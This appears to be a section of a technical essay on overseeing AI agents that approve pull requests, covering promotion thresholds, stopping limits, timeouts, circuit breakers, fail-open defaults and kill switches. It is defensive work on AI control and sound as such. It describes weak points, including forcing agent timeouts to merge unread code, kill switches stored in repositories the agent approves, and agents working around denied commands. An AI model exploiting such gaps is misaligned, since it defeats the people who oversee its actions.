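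Later outcomes, such as reverts, incidents and bug fixes, don't depend on what anyone thought at the time of review. The company should track them the same way for human-approved and agent-approved changes, and compare changes of similar risk. But if the company stops counting after 30 days, it will miss a bug in code that runs only at the end of the financial year.

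## Thresholds for giving the agent more authority

Once a company has a measure of the agent's performance that it trusts, it needs to set two separate numbers in advance. The promotion threshold is the measured result the agent must reach before it gets more authority. The stopping limit is the result at which the company pauses or ends authority the agent already has.

Vercel wanted to be 95% confident that developers would revert fewer than 1% of the pull requests that skipped human review, and it would have ended the experiment if the revert rate had passed 5.1%. A rate of 3% would have met neither condition and would have been a reason to leave the agent's authority unchanged and investigate the reverts.

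The gap between the two thresholds is useful because, with only one, an agent close to it could gain and lose the right to approve every few weeks by chance. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for managing agents' permissions, suggests cool-down periods to reduce such switching. It also recommends keeping the history of past changes in protected records instead of relying on the agent to supply it.

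The team should set both numbers before seeing the results, because people who have spent months on an agent will want it to pass. A team that hoped for 1% and got 1.3% can easily persuade itself that 1.5% was a reasonable threshold all along, or that the release tool caused one of the reverts.

### How much a clean record proves

The simplest evidence for promotion is a run of approvals with no bad outcomes. Suppose every approval has the same chance, *p*, of turning out badly, and the outcomes are independent of each other. The chance that one approval turns out well is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* in a row do is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

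(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

Under the statistical rule of three, a company that has seen 300 approvals with no bad outcomes can be 95% confident that their true rate is below about 1%. To be equally confident that the rate is below about 0.1%, it needs 3,000 such approvals.

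Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues explained the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

Pilots of agents that approve pull requests can be just as small. Intercom's initial pilot covered just over 100 pull requests, and developers reverted none of them. By the rule of three, the true revert rate could still have been as high as about 3%, which is above the 1.7% Vercel had before its agent approved anything.

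A record with one bad outcome can still support a bound of 1%, but the company needs roughly 475 approvals instead of 300 because the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*.

There is no standard figure for how low the bound should be. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for recording work that people and agents share, lists the evidence a company should collect before promoting an agent but leaves the thresholds to each field. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, discusses an article that suggests an agent should qualify once people approve about 95% of its proposals without changes. The article gives no measurements to support that figure.

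A better approach is to set the threshold by how much damage a mistake could do. In the earlier invented example, where a bad change took 40 hours to repair, approval without a human made sense only if the chance of a problem was below 1 in 120. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 360 approvals without a problem, or seven weeks at 50 a week. For the change that could cause 4,000 hours of damage, the limit was 1 in 12,000, which would take 36,000 such approvals, or about 14 years. Jarmak concludes that a company's own records can't justify wider autonomy for some actions, even if every outcome so far has been clean, and recommends always keeping human authorisation for the most damaging and irreversible ones.

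### What the rule of three assumes

The rule assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. Suppose 290 of the 300 clean approvals were documentation edits and 10 were configuration changes. The bound for all 300 is 1%, but the exact formula gives 26% for the ten configuration changes alone. If half of next month's approvals are configuration changes, the 1% figure no longer applies.

The mix of pull requests can change without anyone intending it, as it did when Ona's engineers began writing smaller ones. Promotion changes the mix by design, because it lets the agent approve changes that were never part of its record. Jarmak points out that hundreds of clean service restarts don't show that an agent can safely replace passwords and keys. Likewise, 3,000 clean documentation approvals don't show that an agent can safely approve database migrations.

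Independence is also a strong assumption. If a bot makes the same edit in 300 places, the changes may all succeed or fail together, so they count for little more than one case. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) compares confidence with and without this assumption. The two are close at first. As failure-free tests accumulate, confidence that assumes independence approaches certainty, while the more cautious figure rises slowly, peaks and eventually falls towards zero. The fall makes sense because a tester would also see a very long clean run if the tests kept repeating the same easy case.

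The rule also assumes that every failure is noticed. If only half of the bad changes are discovered during the counting period, 300 approvals with no known failures support a bound of 2%, not 1%.

### Checking until the agent passes

Fixing the threshold in advance isn't enough if the team can choose when to check it. Suppose a team wants 95% confidence that the rate of bad outcomes is below 1%, and the agent's true rate is exactly 1%. If the team checks once, after 300 approvals, the agent has about a 5% chance of having no bad outcomes and getting a promotion it doesn't deserve. But if there is a bad outcome, the team might continue to 475 approvals, where one would still meet the threshold, and then if necessary to 630, where two would. Each check is valid on its own, but having three chances to pass raises the agent's chance of promotion to about 9%.

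*Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on online experiments, notes that someone who repeats an ordinary significance test with no limit on attempts, stopping at the first significant result, can be certain of finding one eventually, even when there is no effect.

*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how Netflix tries new software on a small share of its traffic and compares the results with the old version. Developers wanted to catch faults early, so they repeatedly ran statistical tests designed for a single use. Running a test only once was also a problem, because a test run too early could miss a small fault, and one run too late would find a large fault only after it had harmed customers.

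Netflix's solution was sequential testing, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below a chosen level no matter how often the results are checked. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) tested the same idea on 1,000 simulated surveys with no real effect, checking the results after every ten respondents. The conventional test's false positive rate was far above its nominal 5%, while the sequential test's rate stayed under 5%.

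A team without a statistician can simplify promotion by choosing one date or one number of approvals and checking the threshold only then. It can't do that with a stopping limit, because the team has to check for harm all the time.

### Vercel's stopping limits

Before its agent approved anything, Vercel set three conditions that would end the experiment:

- a revert rate above 5.1%, three times the baseline of 1.7%
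- more than 7.2 rollbacks a week, three times the baseline for deployments
- negative sentiment in the team

In a small rollout, chance alone can push the revert rate above three times the baseline. Suppose an agent approves 50 pull requests a week, and each has the baseline 1.7% chance of being reverted. The limit is then 5.1%, so two reverts (4%) stay within it and three (6%) exceed it. The chances of zero, one and two reverts in a week are 42.4% (0.983⁵⁰), 36.7% and 15.5%, which leaves a 5.3% chance of three or more.

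An agent that is no worse than the baseline will break the limit about one week in 19, which gives a roughly even chance of at least one false alarm over a 13-week quarter. The limit also isn't very sensitive. If the true revert rate tripled to 5.1%, the agent would have only a 47% chance of breaking the limit in a given week.

Counting over a longer period greatly reduces the false alarms:

| Period | Approvals | Reverts that break the 5.1% limit | Chance of a false alarm in one period | Expected reverts in the period if the true rate is 10% |
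|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 50 | 3 | 5.3% | 5 |
| 2 weeks | 100 | 6 | 0.7% | 10 |
| 4 weeks | 200 | 11 | 0.07% | 20 |

The last column shows the drawback. If the agent suddenly gets much worse, a team that checks only at the end of four weeks may have merged 20 bad changes by then. Reviewing the last four weeks of results every week would help the team notice sooner, but three good weeks would still partly hide one bad one. Chance probably affected Vercel's results less, because its repository gets over 400 pull requests a week.

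Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter on when to alert the engineers who run a service, describes this trade-off in general terms. It evaluates alerts by how many of their alarms are significant, how many significant events they catch and how quickly they catch them. It also warns that alerts can become oversensitive when traffic is low.

As a compromise, a team could use both a weekly limit and a four-week limit. At 50 approvals a week and a 1.7% revert rate, five or more reverts would occur by chance in only about 1 week in 600, so a weekly limit of five would catch a sudden, large increase with hardly any false alarms. The four-week limit would catch a smaller but lasting increase. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI, instead reduces an agent's authority if its error rate is over the threshold for two cycles in a row. Applied to the weekly limit of three reverts, that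 rule would give a false alarm in about 0.3% of pairs of weeks, but it would always delay the response by a week.

*HAIF* doesn't wait for a second cycle after a critical error. This is sensible, because even a very low revert rate doesn't make up for an approval that exposed customers' data.

The baseline matters as much as the multiple. Vercel's 1.7% covers the repository's pull requests in general, but its agent approves only low-risk ones, and developers reverted just 0.39% of the low-risk pull requests that still got a human review. A limit of 5.1% is three times the general rate but about 13 times the low-risk rate. Three times the low-risk rate would be about 1.2%, which a single revert would exceed at 50 approvals a week. Even if the agent's true revert rate were 0.39%, that would happen in about 18% of weeks. A small team therefore has to accept a looser limit, a longer measurement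 period or frequent false alarms.

It also matters whether the revert rate covers only the agent's approvals or the whole repository. If the agent approves half of all changes and the revert rate for the other half stays at 1.7%, the agent's own rate would have to reach 8.5% before the overall rate reached 5.1%.

The rollback limit is less prone to false alarms. Vercel's figures imply a baseline of 2.4 to 2.8 rollbacks a week, and at that rate eight or more would occur by chance in under 1% of weeks. But the limit doesn't account for the number of releases. If the agent helps developers release twice as often, rollbacks will double even if the code is just as good, and eight or more will then occur by chance in more than one week in ten. A limit on rollbacks per 100 releases would avoid this.

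Vercel doesn't explain how it measured sentiment. The condition is still useful because engineers may notice near misses that never become reverts. But a team that uses it should decide beforehand what counts as negative sentiment, such as a particular result in a short weekly survey.

Reverts also take time to appear, so last week's revert rate is always incomplete. If the baseline counts every revert within 30 days and the live figure covers only the first week, the agent will look safer than it is. The team should count reverts over the same number of days for both.

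Opinions differ on whether breaking a limit should automatically remove an agent's authority. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), a proposed design for AI agents, requires evidence and a recorded human authorisation for promotion, but demotes agents automatically when quality drops. PagerDuty wants its engineering leaders to decide when to withdraw autonomy, because the acceptable level of risk can change for reasons that no measurement shows, such as a major launch. A team can combine the two approaches by pausing the agent's approvals as soon as a limit is broken, then having the leaders decide what happens next. A mistaken pause adds a few days of extra human review, while waiting for a meeting could let more bad changes through.

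### Ways to widen authority

A company can widen an agent's authority by adding repositories, types of change or sources of changes. Vercel is adding repositories, and takes each one through the same three phases as the first. This is slower than switching the agent on everywhere, but a good record on Vercel's website code is weak evidence of how the agent will do on a different codebase.

PagerDuty plans to give the agent more authority by type of change, using fifty groups that each combine a type of work with a level of impact. Impact depends on how far a change reaches and how hard it would be to undo. A group becomes eligible for automatic approval only after PagerDuty has seen enough examples and people have approved a high enough share of them without asking for revisions. Any change that no policy covers goes to a human. In July 2026 the system was still only collecting evidence and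 made no merge decisions.

Fifty groups allow fair comparisons but require a lot of data. If each group needed 300 clean cases, the company would need at least 15,000 pull requests, which would take two and a half years at 500 a month, and longer for rare groups. PagerDuty lets teams apply one policy across several groups, which reduces the wait, but a large safe group could then hide a small dangerous one. PagerDuty's approval rate also measures the agent that writes the code, so a company that wants to give more authority to an approving agent needs a separate record of that agent's decisions.

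Meta's RADAR expands authority separately for each source and evaluates each runbook on its last 60 days. A runbook limited to 10 changes a day can merge at most 600 in that time. If none causes an incident, the rule of three (3 divided by the number of changes) gives an upper bound of 1 incident in 200 changes. The average in Meta's data from the early risk score was about 1 in 600, so even a perfect record wouldn't show that this runbook was better than average. A runbook that merged 2,000 changes a day would have 120,000 changes and a bound of 1 in 40,000, but its changes are so alike that the true bound is probably much looser.

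Daily caps also limit the damage from a faulty runbook. If one runs for three days before anyone notices, a cap of 10 allows at most 30 changes, while a cap of 2,000 allows up to 6,000. Adams and colleagues report that Meta starts with conservative caps and raises them for runbooks with established safety records.

A delay before merging gives people a chance to reject a change that the agent has approved. It works only if somebody looks during that time, so a one-hour delay at three in the morning helps little. PagerDuty expects to need a similar delay, partly so that changes merge during the team's working hours, but hasn't yet worked out how to fit these changes in with manual releases.

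Review after merging removes the wait for a reviewer but still produces a human verdict. RADAR uses it for some human-written changes. This would be a useful intermediate stage for any company, because human verdicts otherwise disappear once approvals become automatic. However, it exposes customers to the change before a human reviewer reads it. Reviewers may also be less willing to object to code that already seems to be working.

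Companies can also relax a risk cut-off. Meta moved one RADAR cut-off from P25 to P50, so that changes in the safer half could qualify instead of only the safest quarter. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR's approval rate then reached 60.31%, but they don't give the earlier rate. They conclude that safety stayed stable, but their revert and incident figures combine all of the roughly 535,000 changes RADAR has reviewed. The figures therefore don't show how often the newly admitted changes were reverted or caused incidents. They also acknowledge that other parts of the system may have changed at the same time.

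A company that relaxes a cut-off should count the newly admitted changes separately until they have a record of their own, because combined figures can hide a serious problem. Suppose an agent has approved 3,000 changes under the old cut-off, 3 of them bad, and then approves 300 newly admitted ones, of which 3 are also bad. The overall rate of bad approvals rises only from 0.1% to 0.18%, but the rate among the new changes is 1%, ten times the old one.

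A team should also make one change at a time. If it adds a repository, raises a cap and shortens a delay in the same week, it won't know which change caused a rise in reverts. Stark reports that Ona changed how it assigned reviewers when it introduced automatic approval, so it's hard to say exactly how much each change contributed to the results.

### After a new model, prompt or policy

An agent's record applies only to the version that produced it. Jarmak argues that changing the model, the prompt or the software around them reopens the question the record was meant to settle. A newer version may be better overall and still miss something the old one caught, as happened when Anthropic strengthened auto mode's classifier. Small prompt changes can matter too, as they did in Jin and Chen's tests.

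Ignoring the old record completely would be wasteful. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much of a self-driving car's safety record in winter should count in summer. In its example, even when an assessor is already 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios count as only about 120 summer ones. The benefit levels off as the winter record grows, so even a huge one can't replace summer testing.

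That ratio wouldn't apply to a new model, because the car's software stays the same in their example. But their reasoning suggests that the company needs some reason to believe the new version is no worse before it gives the old record any weight. A back-test on saved cases, especially past mistakes, can provide one with little effort. *Soei* (2026), a proposed system for tracking the work of coding agents, also replays saved cases, and it automatically lowers the agent's level of autonomy if, for example, a model upgrade makes one of its measures worse.

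If the new version passes the back-test, it should go into shadow mode on live pull requests. Meanwhile, the old version can keep approving changes, so the backlog doesn't grow and the company gets both versions' decisions on the same changes. A new model needs a full shadow run, but a small correction to the prompt may need only a short one. If the only update is to the policy, letting the agent approve a new type of change, the company can limit the shadow run to that type.

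Somebody also has to make sure that no change goes unnoticed. Stark reports that at Ona, the head of product design and engineering must explicitly approve any change to the agent's prompt, the criteria or the evaluation logic. A company that uses another firm's model should specify an exact version where it can, so that an update doesn't change the agent it tested.

Having to requalify each new model limits how strict a promotion threshold a small company can meet. At 50 approvals a week, collecting 3,000 clean cases takes 60 weeks, and the company will probably want a newer model before then.

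## What happens when the agent is slow or does not answer

An agent that has earned its authority can still stop a team from merging anything if it doesn't answer. However good its judgement is, a pull request that needs its verdict can't merge without one.

The harm from a slow or unresponsive agent depends on the merge rules. If the agent's approval is one way to meet the review requirement, a colleague can approve the change instead, and the team loses only the time it takes someone to notice that the agent hasn't answered. If the agent's verdict is a required check, a colleague's approval doesn't replace it, so every pull request waits, possibly including a fix for the agent itself. Even pull requests that the agent would have escalated to a person are held up.

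### How quickly a queue builds up

Little's law gives the average number of cases in progress when cases finish as fast as they arrive:

cases in progress = arrival rate × average delay

Suppose developers submit 40 pull requests an hour and the agent takes 4 minutes to review each one. On average, 40 × 4/60, or about 3, are waiting at any moment. If problems at the company that hosts the model raise the delay to 60 minutes, 40 are waiting, even though developers are submitting changes at the same rate.

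The queue can also grow without limit. Suppose 40 pull requests arrive each hour and the agent can run ten reviews at once. At 4 minutes per review it could finish 150 an hour, but at 60 minutes it finishes only 10, so the queue grows by 30 an hour and reaches 240 after eight hours. Even back at full speed, the agent needs more than two hours to clear the queue because new pull requests keep arriving.

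In its account of training a code reviewer, OpenAI warns, "A system that is slow, noisy, or cumbersome will be bypassed."

When a review agent checks commands, the working agent usually has to wait for each verdict, so short delays add up. In the snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, 720 of 10,000 actions went to Auto-review. If each review took 10 seconds (an invented figure), the working agents would spend two hours waiting. If seven of the reviews hung for 10 minutes, they would add another 70 minutes. OpenAI tracks this added delay in live use.

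### Why the median hides the problem

Little's law uses the average delay, which a few very slow reviews can raise without changing the median. Suppose 99 reviews take 4 minutes each and one hangs for 10 hours. The median is still 4 minutes, but the stuck review accounts for 60% of the total waiting time and raises the average to about 10 minutes. As a result, nearly 7 pull requests are waiting at any moment instead of 3.

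For this reason, engineers also track the 99th percentile, or P99, the time within which 99% of reviews finish. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) gives unusually complete figures. Cloudflare, which runs a network that speeds up and protects websites, uses up to seven specialised AI reviewers on each pull request. A coordinating agent combines their findings and approves the change, withdraws an earlier approval or blocks the merge. Cloudflare says the system doesn't replace human review.

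In its first 30 days, to April 9, 2026, the system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 pull requests. The median review took 3 minutes 39 seconds, and the P99 was 10 minutes 21 seconds. That is a short tail, but about 1,300 reviews, or 44 a day, still took longer. Each pull request had 2.7 reviews on average, so if slow reviews were distributed at random, about 1 pull request in 37 would have one. The figures cover completed reviews, so they may leave out some that failed.

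Using several reviewers at once makes a slow review more likely. If each of seven specialists has a 1% chance of being slow, there is a 6.8% chance that at least one is, and the coordinator then has to wait for it or continue without it.

With other products, some reviews take much longer to arrive. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) measured the time from the opening of an agent-written pull request to its first AI review. The median was 2.6 minutes for Codex and 17.7 minutes for Copilot, and a quarter of Copilot's first reviews took longer than 73.9 minutes. These figures show how long an author might wait, but they don't isolate the reviewer's speed, because some of the time may have passed before anyone asked Copilot for a review.

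### Time limits

The simplest defence is to stop waiting after a set time. Cloudflare gives each specialist 5 minutes, except the code-quality reviewer, which gets 10 because it reads more files. The specialists together get 25 minutes, and then the system aborts any that are still running. This overall limit is a latency budget, a total that the separate steps share.

Cloudflare also stops any specialist that has run for 60 seconds without producing output, since it has probably crashed. Cloudflare's developers often cancelled reviews that were working normally, because a model that is thinking hard can also look as if it has crashed. The team almost eliminated this problem by adding a message every 30 seconds to say that the model was still thinking.

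A time limit that is too short can cause an outage by itself. Suppose reviews normally take 4 minutes and the limit is 5. If the model slows down by 30%, reviews take 5 minutes 12 seconds, so each one times out 12 seconds before it would have finished. If the system then retries them all, it sends the slow model even more work.

*Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes how its engineers choose a time limit. They decide what share of healthy requests they are willing to cut off, such as 1 in 1,000, and set the limit at the time within which the other 99.9% finish. If Cloudflare had set its overall limit at the P99, the time within which 99% of reviews finished, it would have cut off about 1,300 otherwise successful reviews in a month.

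The right time limit also depends on how quickly a person would review the change instead. At Cloudflare, the median wait for a first human review was often measured in hours, so waiting 25 minutes for the agent before asking a person adds little to the delay. A team whose members usually answer within half an hour should give up on the agent sooner.

### Retries

Many failures last only a moment, and a second attempt succeeds. But AWS calls retries "selfish", because each one takes more of the server's time to improve a single caller's chances. If the server is failing because it is overloaded, retries make the overload worse.

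AWS therefore recommends few retries, each after a longer pause than the last. It also adds a random amount of time, called jitter, to each pause. Without jitter, 40 reviews that failed together would all retry at the same moment.

Retries also multiply when several layers of software each make their own. AWS gives the example of a request that passes through five layers, each of which tries three times. The last layer receives 3⁵, or 243, times the normal load. According to Anthropic, Claude Code retries temporary failures up to 10 times before it reports an error, so a review program that ran Claude Code and made three attempts of its own could accidentally send 33 requests for one verdict. It's better to retry in only one layer.

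AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* recommends capping the number of retries or the total time, because a backlog of retries can keep a system failing after the original fault is gone. Cloudflare, for example, starts a retry only if at least 2 minutes of the overall time budget remain.

### Substitute models

If one model keeps failing, the system can switch to another. Cloudflare's system falls back to the previous generation in the same family, for example from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.6. It does this only for errors another model might avoid, such as an overloaded server. It doesn't switch for a wrong password, which would fail with any model, or for a pull request that is too long for the first model, which Cloudflare treats as too long for the substitute too.

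Cloudflare's engineers can also disable a whole provider from a central setting when it is down, without releasing new code. Running reviews then switch to other models within five seconds.

The substitute keeps the queue moving, but it is a different reviewer and, like any new model, needs its own track record. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at both spotting risk and working out what the user wanted, so an older or smaller substitute will probably make more mistakes.

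Live use would build that record too slowly. If the agent approves 50 pull requests a week and the substitute handles 1% of them, the substitute approves one every two weeks. Collecting the 300 clean approvals needed for a 1% bound would take more than eleven years. The company should put the substitute through the usual back-test and shadow run before an outage. Until it passes, it can comment on pull requests while people approve them.

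If the default model for classifying commands in Claude Code's auto mode isn't available from a customer's provider, or company policy excludes it, Claude Code uses the model already running the session, or an Opus model if the session runs on Fable. Published miss rates for auto mode may not hold for these substitutes.

### Circuit breakers

Time limits and retries work on one review at a time, so during an outage every new pull request would go through the same useless wait. A circuit breaker uses the failures of earlier requests to spare later ones. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* describes its three states:

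- **Closed:** requests go to the model as usual, while the breaker counts recent failures. If there are too many within a set period, it opens.
- **Open:** the breaker refuses every request immediately, so the system can turn to a substitute or a person. After a set time, the breaker becomes half-open.
- **Half-open:** the breaker lets a few trial requests through. If they succeed, it closes again. If any of them fails, it reopens and the timer restarts.

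The names come from electrical circuits, where current flows when the circuit is closed. Cloudflare keeps a separate breaker for each tier of model, so trouble with one tier doesn't cut off the others. Two minutes after a breaker opens, it lets a single request through as a test.

A circuit breaker counts failures, so it can't trip until calls have failed. If the model hangs and each call has a 3-minute limit, the breaker records no failure for the first 3 minutes. At 40 pull requests an hour, two more will arrive in that time. Microsoft warns that a breaker gives only partial protection when time limits are long.

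AWS is less keen on circuit breakers, because they add a second mode of operation that is hard to test and can delay recovery. It prefers to give each client a limited number of retries, and then allow more only at a slow, fixed rate. For an approving agent, a simple breaker still seems reasonable, since if it stays open a few minutes too long, people only have to do a few extra reviews. But the team should test the breaker by cutting off the model in a copy of the system.

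### The defences in order

The pseudocode below puts these defences together, with invented time limits:

```
review(pull_request):
    version  = pull_request.latest_version
    deadline = now + 25 minutes

    for model in [main_model, qualified_substitute]:
        for pause in [0, 15 seconds, 60 seconds]:
            wait(pause + small random time)
            time_left = deadline - now
            if time_left < 2 minutes:
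                return send_to_human("out of time")
            if not breaker[model].allows_request():
                break                        # go to the next model
            answer = ask(model, version, limit = min(3 minutes, time_left))
            breaker[model].record(answer)
            if answer is a valid verdict:
                return apply(answer, version, pull_request)
            if no retry or other model could help:
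                return send_to_human(answer.error)

    return send_to_human("no model answered")

apply(answer, version, pull_request):
    if a person has already decided:
        return
    if version is not pull_request.latest_version:
        return review(pull_request)          # the code has changed
    if answer is "approve":
        approve(version)
    else:
        send_to_human(answer.reasons)
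```

If both models hang, the six attempts take about 21 minutes, and then the pull request goes to a person. The model only returns an answer, and the program around it submits the approval. The program also has to check that the answer contains a verdict, because a call can finish without an error and still return nothing useful.

### "Fail open" and "fail closed"

Engineers often say that a system "fails open" or "fails closed" when a part breaks. An electric lock that fails open unlocks when the power goes out, and one that fails closed stays locked. These terms are confusing for code review because there are three possible results. The change can go through without review, wait until the agent recovers, or go to a person.

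Vercel lists "fail-open" among its safeguards, meaning that if the model fails or gives an invalid answer, the pull request is not approved automatically and gets an ordinary human review. This is fail-open in the sense that people can still merge, but it could also be called fail-closed because the failure doesn't approve any code. A policy should avoid both terms and state what happens to the pull request.

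To compare the three results, suppose the agent is down for three hours at a company with 40 pull requests an hour. As in the earlier invented examples, the agent normally approves 40% of pull requests, and a human review takes 20 minutes.

| When the agent gives no verdict | Effect on the 120 pull requests | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| Let the change through | all 120 can merge without review, including the 72 that the agent would have escalated | fail open |
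| Block the change | all 120 wait for up to three hours | fail closed |
| Send it to a person | people review 48 more than usual, which takes 16 hours of their time | either |

If changes go through when the agent fails, an attacker could also make it time out, perhaps with an enormous file, and merge code that nobody has read. If the changes go to a human reviewer instead, someone still reviews the attacker's code. Ignoring a failure is fine for parts of the system that don't guard anything. Cloudflare's usage tracker, for example, gives up after 2 seconds so that it never delays a review.

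Blocking is as safe as asking a person, and it makes sense for a short outage or for changes that can wait until morning. It does harm when the change is an urgent repair.

Human review is usually the best fallback, but it only works if people have time. At Vercel, reviewers' workload fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over 5 after the agent began approving changes. If the agent were down for a week, their workload would more than double without warning, and rushed reviewers would probably miss more problems. A company that relies heavily on its agent should decide in advance which pull requests people would review first and which would wait.

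### Cloudflare's emergency override

A system that can block merges needs an override. At Cloudflare, a human reviewer can write "break glass" in a comment, and the system approves the pull request whatever the AI reviewers find. The system checks for this comment before it starts the review, so the override works even when no model is available. Each override applies to one pull request, unlike a kill switch, which stops the agent from approving any.

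Engineers at Cloudflare used the override 288 times in the first 30 days, about ten times a day, or on 0.6% of pull requests. The company is proud of that figure, which suggests that the system rarely gets in the way of urgent work. But engineers also seldom have anything to override, because the system leans towards approval and doesn't block an otherwise clean change over a single warning. The figure also combines overrides for emergencies and outages with those for simple disagreements with the AI reviewers. A team that asked for a reason each time would learn whether it had a reliability problem or an accuracy problem. It should also have someone check the overridden changes afterwards, since the override can otherwise become the quickest way to merge.

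### Timeouts and denials in coding agents

If an agent that approves commands does not answer, there may be nobody else to ask, because the user may have left the working agent to run overnight. Blocking the command is then the only safe choice. Claude Code denies an action that gets no verdict from Anthropic's servers "rather than run it unreviewed". *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (2026), a blog post about Codex that uses an earlier name for Auto-review, reports that Codex also blocks an action if the review times out, fails or returns a malformed answer. In one case, an error left a review marked as completed without an assessment, and Codex denied the action.

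The working agent should be told whether a command was blocked because the reviewer judged it dangerous or because the review timed out. After a denial, OpenAI's Codex tells the working agent not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. It reports timeouts separately and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action is unsafe.

Without this distinction, a slow connection could make the agent abandon a good plan. It could also end the session's current task, because Codex interrupts the working agent after 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews. OpenAI calls this a circuit breaker too, but it guards against an agent that keeps asking for things it shouldn't have, and a run of timeouts is not evidence of that.

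Anthropic has a separate limit for missing verdicts. Auto mode stops the turn after ten responses in a row without one, so the agent doesn't keep repeating a request that can't get a verdict. Claude Code also pauses before some of these denials so that the next attempt doesn't follow immediately. If the conversation is too long for Claude Code's own classifier to check and Claude Code can't shorten it, an interactive session instead shows the user an ordinary permission prompt.

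Teams should also record timeouts separately from denials, because the two problems have different fixes. If an agent times out on 5% of safe commands, the team needs a faster service, but if it denies 5% of them, the team needs a better prompt or model.

### Approvals that arrive too late

A slow answer can be more dangerous than no answer. Suppose the online shop's agent starts to review a pull request at 10:00. At 10:05 the developer adds a change to how customers log in, and at 10:20 the agent approves the version it read. If the approval applies to the whole pull request and automatic merging is on, the login change merges even though neither the agent nor a person has read it.

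A setting that cancels approvals when new edits arrive may not stop a slow agent from approving an edit it has not read, because the approval comes after the edit. The safest rule is that an approval counts only for the exact version the agent read. The pseudocode checks the version before it approves, but a developer could still add an edit between the check and the approval, so the code-hosting platform should enforce the rule too. A team can test this in a copy of the repository by submitting an approval for an old version.

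Adams and colleagues report a similar safeguard in Meta's RADAR, where only the latest published version of a change written by a person is eligible. Cloudflare runs a new review when a developer adds code, and the system can withdraw its earlier approval if it finds new problems. The old approval still stands for the few minutes before the new review finishes, unless the platform cancels it at once.

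Some Claude Code users install small programs, called hooks, that can alter a command before it runs. If a hook does this after the server has reviewed the command, auto mode can deny the command because the review no longer covers what would run. Claude Code also discards a verdict that arrives after the user has switched to a permission mode that wouldn't have required the check.

Giving up on a request doesn't always cancel it. AWS points out that a call that timed out may still have taken effect. If the agent can submit approvals itself, the company might hand a pull request to a person at 10:25, the person might request changes at 10:30, and the agent's approval from the abandoned request might arrive at 10:35. The company can avoid this by letting only the surrounding program submit the agent's approvals, as long as that program ignores answers to requests it has abandoned.

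Microsoft suggests that a circuit breaker can save the requests it refused and send them again when the service recovers. For an agent that approves pull requests, the program should first drop those that a person has already decided, then fetch the latest version of the rest.

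## How the kill switch works

A kill switch is a control outside the agent that immediately removes its power to approve pull requests, without a new software release. A company needs one in case the agent answers promptly but wrongly, because time limits and circuit breakers only deal with an agent that doesn't answer. Once the switch is used, the agent can go on commenting, but a person has to approve every pull request until somebody restores the agent's power to approve.

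### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the US financial regulator, describes a stockbroker that couldn't stop an automated system quickly. In July 2012, a technician installing new code missed one of the eight servers that sent customers' orders to the stock exchanges. That server still contained a feature Knight had stopped using in 2003. When the market opened on August 1, new orders activated the feature, and the server kept buying and selling after it had filled them. Knight's system made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes, and the company lost over $460 million.

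Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring tool didn't display the limit, sent no alerts and wasn't connected to the system that placed the orders.

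Knight also had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, and those servers then started making the same mistake as the eighth.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, according to the SEC (2013). An agent that approves pull requests does damage more slowly, and a staged release or a revert can limit the damage. But at its busiest, Meta's RADAR reviews 25,000 pull requests a day, or nearly 800 in 45 minutes. A team that finds a serious fault in such an agent should stop it first, then look for the cause.

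### Where to put the switch

The program that submits the agent's approvals should read the switch immediately before each one. If it reads the switch only when a review begins, a review that started at 13:58 can still produce an approval at 14:02, after someone turned the agent off at 14:00. The check could look like this:

```
may_approve(pull_request):
    for scope in [everything, pull_request.repository, pull_request.source]:
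        if read_switch(scope) is not "on":     # off, missing or unreadable
            return no
    return yes
```

If the program can't read the switch, it approves nothing and sends the pull request to a person. Cloudflare's central setting for turning model providers on and off has the opposite default, so a provider with no entry stays available. That suits model selection, where a missing entry shouldn't stop reviews, but it would be dangerous in a kill switch because accidentally deleting an entry would restore the agent's authority to approve. Cloudflare's setting isn't a kill switch for approvals, since reviews continue with another model when a provider is turned off, but a kill switch with the same design would also take effect within seconds.

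The switch shouldn't be a file in a repository where the agent approves changes, or a pull request could turn the agent back on. As a similar precaution, the classifier in Anthropic's auto mode ignores auto-mode rules in a project's own settings files, because a repository could otherwise bring in rules that loosen the check (Anthropic). A feature flag is an obvious way to build a kill switch, and auto mode also blocks Claude from changing production feature flags by default, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

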